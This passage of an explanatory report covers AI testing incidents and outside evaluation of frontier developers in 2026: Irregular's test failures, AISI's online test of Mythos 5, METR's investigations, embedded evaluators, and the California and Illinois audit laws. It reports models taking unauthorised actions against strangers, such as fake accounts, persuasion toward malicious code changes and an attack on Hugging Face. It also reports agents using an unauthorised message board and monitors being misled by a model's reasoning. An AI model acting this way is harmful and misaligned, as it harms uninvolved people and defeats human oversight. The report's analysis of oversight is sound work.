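For several weeks, outsiders could not find out how many of Irregular's clients were affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular on 7 August whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only ones. A spokesperson declined to answer and said that there were "no current open issues". If Constantin's timeline is right, Irregular had already told Google about its case by then. Contractors often owe their clients confidentiality, which may explain the refusal, but other possible victims needed the answer.

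Irregular's review of the failure, published on 14 August, did not give the total number of attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the wording made several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular had one fault to fix, but Anthropic alone had to explain at least four incidents to different victims.

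A shared contractor is useful when it passes a warning from one client to the others, as Irregular apparently did for Meta. But one error by that contractor can also spoil tests at four of the largest developers at once. If all four pass tests run by the same contractor, a buyer might count these as four independent checks, although a fault in the test environment could affect all of them. The shortage of alternatives also makes it harder to drop a contractor that fails. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with Irregular.

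### When the tester opens the connection on purpose

AISI had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet with its cyber safeguards off, so its case involved no misunderstanding about access. The institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions there. Press accounts differ on the details. Attack of the Fanboy says the model tried to get into a service through fake accounts that imitated real people. StartupCafe describes what seems to be the same episode as an attempt to talk real people into approving malicious changes to an open-source software project.

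Anthropic replied that the tests were "not representative" of its production models, and OpenAI made a similar point about its own models in AISI's tests. Both are right that ordinary customers get a model with more safeguards. But anyone Mythos 5 contacted during the test had not agreed to take part and was dealing with the version that had fewer safeguards.

There is a case for running some tests online, because a model may behave differently on a convincing copy of the internet, and a tester who never allows access could miss what it would do on the real one. Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of online tests against their risk. The developer and the tester get most of the information from such a test, while strangers bear part of the risk, as the bank customers do in the earlier example of a developer that skips a month of testing.

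### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI began stopping the test behind the Hugging Face attack soon after its alert of 19 July, and blocked it from running on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. Staff then found another copy from the family, which the shutdown had missed, and switched it off on 29 July. Work could resume only case by case, under tighter limits on network access and closer monitoring. OpenAI has also said that it slowed some of its research, according to Mother Jones.

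Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber tests and held back outside testing of unreleased models for longer. It also suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It had moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work since the spring, but it admits the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

By 31 August outside tests were running again under a new set of practices. Testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must do the following:

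- Confirm before each test that the sandbox has no internet access, unless they have arranged an exception with Anthropic.
- Have the model try to break out under close human supervision, and check that the exercise has a solution.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, in the form of instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works as an instruction if somebody has left a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
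- Monitor the model during the test, and end the run if it leaves the permitted targets.

These rules address most of what went wrong at Irregular. One developer, Anthropic, sets them for its partners and says it follows them internally too. Irregular has promised its own recommendations.

The arrangement also gives the developer more power over its testers. In Gujarat, factories had too much influence over their auditors, and here Anthropic decides what an outside tester must do before it gets a model. A developer whose model could attack strangers has good reason to insist that testers check for an open connection, and the check does not make them more lenient. But if Anthropic alone judges whether a tester has complied, it could use the rules to reject a tester whose findings it dislikes. An independent body could inspect test environments without that motive.

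### The terms of METR's investigations

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of the report as reprinted by beSpacific (2026). They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they had marked.

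OpenAI had defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The Indian Express criticised the company for dictating the terms, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had invited the researchers in. The chosen dates covered the week when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but left out most of the period when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for information about those decisions.

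Because they had little time, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models involved. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that its analysis often accepted the agents' reasoning too readily. The team did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tried some new automatic monitors on its own incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

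Anthropic gave METR wider terms for investigating its own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read records from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a separate METR study of how Anthropic uses AI in its research.

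METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Unless a law required this, it would depend on developers' cooperation. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting is voluntary. He wants to make reporting compulsory.

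## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders learn about a developer's tests and accidents mainly from the developer itself and the few investigators it lets in. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work at the developer's offices with some of the access its own staff have. Ordinary testers get a model and perhaps some documents, while embedded evaluators can also look through internal records, ask employees about them and follow up on things the developer did not think to mention. By late November both companies had announced terms, and Anthropic's were considerably more generous.

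### From private reviews to a public pledge

Outsiders had already seen confidential material in 2025, when METR reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

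METR could comment publicly on some of what it read. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. An updated version of the review covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

OpenAI controlled more tightly what evaluators could publish. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The two had an escort on site and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the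 public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the progress of AI models. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports, and Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

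In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more flexible.

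### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. That prospect gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it may well be strict anyway.

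Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic can still require redactions, and the evaluator can object to them in public.

METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The exceptions are customers' data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

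Evaluators normally cannot see the architecture because they may also work for Anthropic's competitors, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. If Anthropic redacted the amount of computing power used to train a model, for example, METR could say publicly that it thought the redaction was unjustified, as long as it did not reveal the figure.

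Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything, because some information would help attackers and some is commercially valuable. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

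Accenture, a consulting company, will also evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. It will test the models, try to make them misbehave, and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says this partnership is at an early stage and gives Accenture less access and weaker publication rights than METR has. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four pilots

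OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued the company over a series of incidents that the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". OpenAI said assessors would get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needed.

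Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will look at whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether the safeguards would notice. Apollo has broken this down into four claims that it can check:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
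- Someone monitoring the models would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, partly to find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can choose what to investigate in that run, within limits on access and resources that it agrees with OpenAI. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. The two also have a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

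Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. The two organizations intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

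Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. In ISO/IEC's terms, Goodfire's work seems closer to a first-party check than to an outside assessment.

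Transluce cannot finish its six weeks before about mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March. Until the first reports appear, the terms the assessors accepted are the main evidence about how independent these assessments are.

### Who may see and publish what

The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are the most complete. The details for METR come from NDTV and Infobae, while Transluce published its own. Apollo's details come from its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz and Mother Jones, and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

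| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks; OpenAI approves each member |
| Systems and documents | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour; OpenAI can withhold material for security, commercial or technical reasons | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
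| Contact with employees | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | Approved researchers |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
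| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports; a finding based on talks with employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | METR can criticise redactions in public | Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

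Suppose an employee mentions over lunch that colleagues skipped a safety test on an unreleased model to meet a deadline. At Anthropic, METR could check whether the test was run and publish what it found, unless the details fell under one of the agreed exceptions.

At OpenAI, Apollo would first have to check whether the employee was on the approved list. If not, it would have to involve the company before discussing the matter properly, and the employee might prefer to drop the subject. Even if the employee was approved, Apollo could publish the story only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, since an employee may be wrong about a test, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that is hard to prove from documents.

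Transluce could not publish the finding if the model was internal-only. The finding would appear only in its complete report to the board's safety committee, which oversees OpenAI's management. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under these terms, an evaluator that had found a fault in that model beforehand could have warned the committee but could not have published a warning that Hugging Face might read.

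The wording on redactions matters for the same reason. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator reads is non-public, so a right to request redactions of "other non-public information" could cover almost any detail. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not how serious it was.

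OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. In June its legal staff had to approve METR's post, and the researchers who came in July could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their work.

### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that develops standards for outside evaluations, published an open letter on 18 September, six days after the two pledges. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and so have an interest in wider access and secure funding, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

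1. Evaluators must be independent and control their own reports. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may request redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
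4. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a harsh report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

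The letter also cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have already used it in other work, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. The letter says far more work is needed before such conditions make embedded evaluation effective.

The Forum has not endorsed the following interpretation of how far the companies meet these conditions. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest. It meets the condition on access except for the model architecture, which the letter would not exempt. Its narrow redaction categories also fit the condition on openness.

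OpenAI's pilots fall further short on access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Jacob Steinhardt, its chief executive, had signed the Forum's letter eight weeks earlier. Transluce presumably decided that a limited pilot was better than none, and a small evaluator may have little power to insist on more. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also goes beyond what the letter allows, because it applies even to results that would endanger nothing.

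OpenAI does better on variety, with four assessors who have different specialities, while Anthropic has given only METR its highest level of access. If METR misjudges something at Anthropic, no other outsider is well placed to notice. OpenAI has also given Transluce a direct route to the board's safety committee, as the letter recommends.

Protection against retaliation is harder to judge from a contract, because a developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. Transluce's second, larger assessment is still under negotiation, so OpenAI could narrow it after an unfavorable first report. SecureBio is in a similar position at Anthropic while it waits to hear whether it will get more access.

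### How much confidence could these assessments give?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, instead proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At levels 2 and 3, the auditor sees more confidential material, examines more of the company and takes less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

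On a rough reading, Transluce's six weeks with selected tests would count as level 1. METR's work at Anthropic could reach level 2, since it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. Neither comes near level 4, because the evaluators work on the developer's computers and read the developer's own records, and a dishonest developer could delete something before they arrived.

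An honest company might not know what it had left out, as happened when Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a batch of records. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions of its early 2026 study, except where its report noted otherwise. But METR can't vouch for records it wasn't shown.

Even with better access, evaluators would still be limited by what their tests can measure. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together. An evaluator with full access could therefore still be wrong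 about how a model will behave after release, but it could more easily find out whether the developer had ignored its own results.

### The argument over access at OpenAI

The companies have serious reasons to be careful. The details an evaluator needs to judge a risk may also be the developer's most valuable secrets, and Reuters' sources described this as a main obstacle in the talks. Developers also worry that evaluators' staff could take what they learn to a rival, and evaluators can be targets for hackers. METR disclosed that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer would want to know how sure METR is before showing it unreleased models.

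OpenAI's critics mostly object to its limits on evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had made much the same argument for bringing in outsiders, saying that outside assessments help protect against blind spots.

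A narrow scope is useful when evaluators have only six weeks, because a team that tries to cover the whole company may end up with only impressions. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to check. But if the developer chooses the questions, it can steer evaluators away from awkward ones. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had this problem because OpenAI set the dates.

Slack messages could include customers' data or legal advice, so OpenAI would need some way to keep those from evaluators. Its list of approved contacts is harder to justify by the need for secrecy. Anthropic also worries about leaks, but it still lets employees talk to evaluators fairly freely, relying on company computers, binding agreements and a team kept separate from the rest of METR. It is too early to know whether those precautions will work, but if they do, OpenAI will have less reason to keep its list.

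OpenAI says that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can seek formal company statements on what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety has made this harder for critics to accept. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been "just an awkward overpromise". He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and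 are not just hired for a specific job.

NPR's story does not give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three, and their later criticism does not prove that the company fired them for supporting outside evaluators. OpenAI's reply to the critics concerns the assessments themselves, which it presents as a first phase. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make the assessors' work harder, because an employee who has seen a contact for outside investigators lose his job may hesitate to tell Apollo about a skipped test.

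### Who pays the evaluators

METR has previously said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. It relies on donors, and in August announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its pilot either. Neither organisation would lose revenue by criticising its host, but either could lose access.

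By contrast, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, so METR's $71 million would last about four months at that rate.

Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude models. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

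The Forum's conditions would allow Anthropic to pay an evaluator, provided the fee did not depend on the findings. But they rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the company, as Accenture does. Anthropic's own requirements, as Clubic describes them, also exclude evaluators that depend on it financially.

In the model of the Gujarat auditors, a lenient report becomes more tempting as the value of future business grows. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator expects to earn $100 million in profit from other work for a developer, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by five percentage points. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator $5 million in expected profit. Accenture also has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients, however, and might decide that a lenient report was the greater risk. It can also hire many people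 quickly, which is an advantage over a nonprofit.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal. It said the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but that it was paying Accenture itself because neither source existed yet.

In a pooled scheme, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent board would hire the evaluators. An evaluator that criticised a developer would keep its income as long as the board was satisfied with its work, much as in the Gujarat experiment. But if the scheme were voluntary, an angry developer could leave. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it would need a law.

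Government funding would end evaluators' financial ties to developers, but evaluators would then depend on public budgets and on politicians who may want their country's companies to release models quickly.

Even if someone else paid evaluators, developers could still choose them and decide what they may see. METR took no fee from OpenAI that would have made it beholden to the company, but it still needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers to publish its June evaluation.

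## Licensed verifiers and compulsory audits in the United States

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own outside evaluators and can stop inviting them back. In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on outside checks of AI developers. California's law regulates auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Illinois's law requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year but has few rules about who qualifies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license private verifiers nationwide.

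### Regulatory markets

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. As Scholl summarises the idea, the government sets safety standards as outcomes and leaves the methods open. It licenses private companies, now usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet the standards. Developers that volunteer must get a certificate from an IVO and gain some protection from lawsuits in return. An IVO that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

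Hadfield and Clark's 2023 paper went further by proposing that governments require companies to buy the service. Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted a voluntary version to lawmakers.

Suppose a government decided that payment agents may send no more than one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account. One IVO might test agents on forged invoices, while another monitored live payments. The government would not need to know which method was better, because it could count the misdirected payments among each IVO's clients and withdraw the licence of any IVO whose clients kept missing the target.

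Shana Mansbach of Fathom made the case for licensed verifiers at a panel in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). She argued that ordinary regulation is too slow for AI and that few people outside the leading developers have the expertise to write detailed rules. Governments could instead ask for outcomes such as child safety, data privacy and controllability. Companies would volunteer for verification because a certificate would clarify their liability, help them get insurance and impress buyers such as school superintendents. Another panellist, the Japanese policy expert Hiroki Hibuka, doubted that executives would pay for verification without a clear economic benefit. He suggested that governments could create one by buying only verified AI.

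Wrong payments are frequent enough to count, but the laws described below are mainly about catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose a careless IVO has five clients, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none causes one in ten years is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. For a careful IVO whose clients each have a 0.1 percent chance, it is about 95 percent. After a decade, the government would probably have seen no catastrophe from either, so it would have to judge IVOs by their methods, which requires the expertise that Mansbach says is scarce.

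### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Lawmakers later replaced the whole text with a plan for AI verifiers, in drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source and Senator Jerry McNerney as its author.

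Under the first draft of the AI legislation, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from unsafe ones. If a certified model injured somebody, its developer would have had an affirmative defence, so it could have defeated the lawsuit by proving it held the certificate. The next draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

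The final law contains neither, nor does it include the state commission that lawmakers had added by January 2026. In June, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that commission was going to write two sets of standards for assessing AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The work has now gone to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which will write criteria for verifiers but does not have to specify how safe an AI system must be.

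The definition of an audit also changed. In an earlier draft, an audit assessed whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. At the bank with the payment agent, an auditor could meet this definition by confirming that staff have a procedure for testing the stop button, without testing the button itself.

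California has therefore adopted licensing from the regulatory market model but has not set outcomes for IVOs to achieve, so an IVO cannot lose its status for failing to achieve one.

### California's two tiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405, which sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or carry out one of these audits without registering. An applicant lists its certifications, the California laws it audits against and the standards it uses, and describes its services in up to 500 words. It need not pass an examination, and the public register must state that California does not endorse anyone on it.

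Registered auditors must follow these rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count.
- They may not audit a system or process that they helped to design, build or run.
- They may not assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.
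- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

The last rule was stricter in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final text allows an auditor to ask the client for a job within days of signing a favourable report.

The rule on business relationships could bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic in California because the two companies do so much other business together. But the phrase "reasonably be expected to impair" is open to interpretation, and the agency has not yet applied it to anyone.

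The audit report must explain what the auditor could not assess, including any important gaps in access to systems or information. For example, if a developer refused to let an auditor speak to its safety staff, the report would have to mention it. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the client. The auditor keeps its evidence for ten years.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the new rules on reports and independence. The state's accountancy board, which already disciplines them, will also investigate complaints about their AI audits. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market, but those standards were not written for frontier models.

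IVOs form a voluntary tier above the register. An auditor that wants the title must show expertise in assessing AI risks and tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it plans to use. Clients may pay it market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Once approved, the IVO reports every year on its methods and any changes in its funding. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will have some influence over who verifies them.

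Neither law requires a developer or a bank to hire an auditor. A company can avoid a strict IVO by choosing a registered auditor that is not an IVO, or by having no audit.

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 offers companies one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a company's audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq (2026), the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

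Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $50 million. Under the first draft, a certificate would defeat the lawsuit, so it would be worth $50 million. Under the final law, an audit could only help persuade the court. If that cut the chance of losing to 4.5 percent, the audit would be worth $5 million. A developer that expected the audit to cost $10 million in fees and delay would buy it under the first draft but not under the final law.

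The stronger protection would also have made it more attractive to shop for a lenient verifier, because a certificate worth $50 million to a developer would have been worth the same whether the IVO spent a year or a week on it. Under the final wording, the injured person's lawyers can tell the court that the auditor barely looked at the model, so a thorough audit should be more useful to the developer than a hasty one. The lawyers might also use the audit against the developer if it identified the fault and the developer did nothing, since the law specifies only that the audit is relevant, not which side it should help.

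OpenAI cannot use the clause for the incidents behind the lawsuit California brought against it in autumn 2026, because the agency had not yet published any audit standards. The lawsuit may still reveal things that outside evaluators did not see, because a court can order a company to hand over records and make its employees answer questions under oath, while evaluators have only the access they negotiated. But a lawsuit over harm starts after the damage is done, and a final award can take many years, as it did for the women with PIP implants.

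### The September order

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. Mondaq reports that the agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. The register will also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. Auditors can still legally work without registration until January 2029.

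The order also told the agency to consult national experts on stricter measures and send its recommendations to the governor's office by 16 November. The group had four questions to consider:

- whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers;
- whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks, public reports and risk assessments;
- whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models;
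- whether developers should have to report more incidents, including those in which they lose control of a model.

Requiring AI developers to host independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the voluntary schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI into a legal duty. The requirement would help most if the state also decided what IVOs could see. Otherwise, OpenAI could comply by offering approved contacts and selected documents, much as it does in its pilots.

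Verifying a kill switch would be difficult because an IVO would need an inventory of every copy of the model, including those on rented computers, and a way to check that the inventory was complete. OpenAI overlooked a copy when it shut down the research model's family after the Hugging Face attack, and an IVO that only watched the company switch off the main copy would have reported a success.

### Annual audits in Illinois

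Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times. The law will impose the same cost on their large rivals. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers.

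The audit applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total number of operations. A company with less revenue that has trained such a model has to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but it does not need an audit.

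Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the thresholds if that is later. Levi and colleagues describe an annual audit of compliance with the whole act and of the company's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a narrower audit, covering the requirements for the company's "frontier AI framework". The framework is a public document that explains how the company handles catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

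The framework must cover many of the right subjects, including tests before release, the security of unreleased models, the response to incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. But each developer writes its own. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that a model is safe to release unless it succeeds in 90 percent of simulated cyberattacks. A model that succeeds in 89 percent passes, and the auditor can truthfully report that the developer followed its framework. The act does not require a better threshold, even if the auditor thinks this one is absurd.

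Checking a company against its own promises can still be useful. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI followed its written incident procedures when it responded to the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack. That audit would have covered the weeks that the outside investigators' terms mostly left out. With only one audit a year, though, this might have happened many months after the attack.

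#### What happens after the audit

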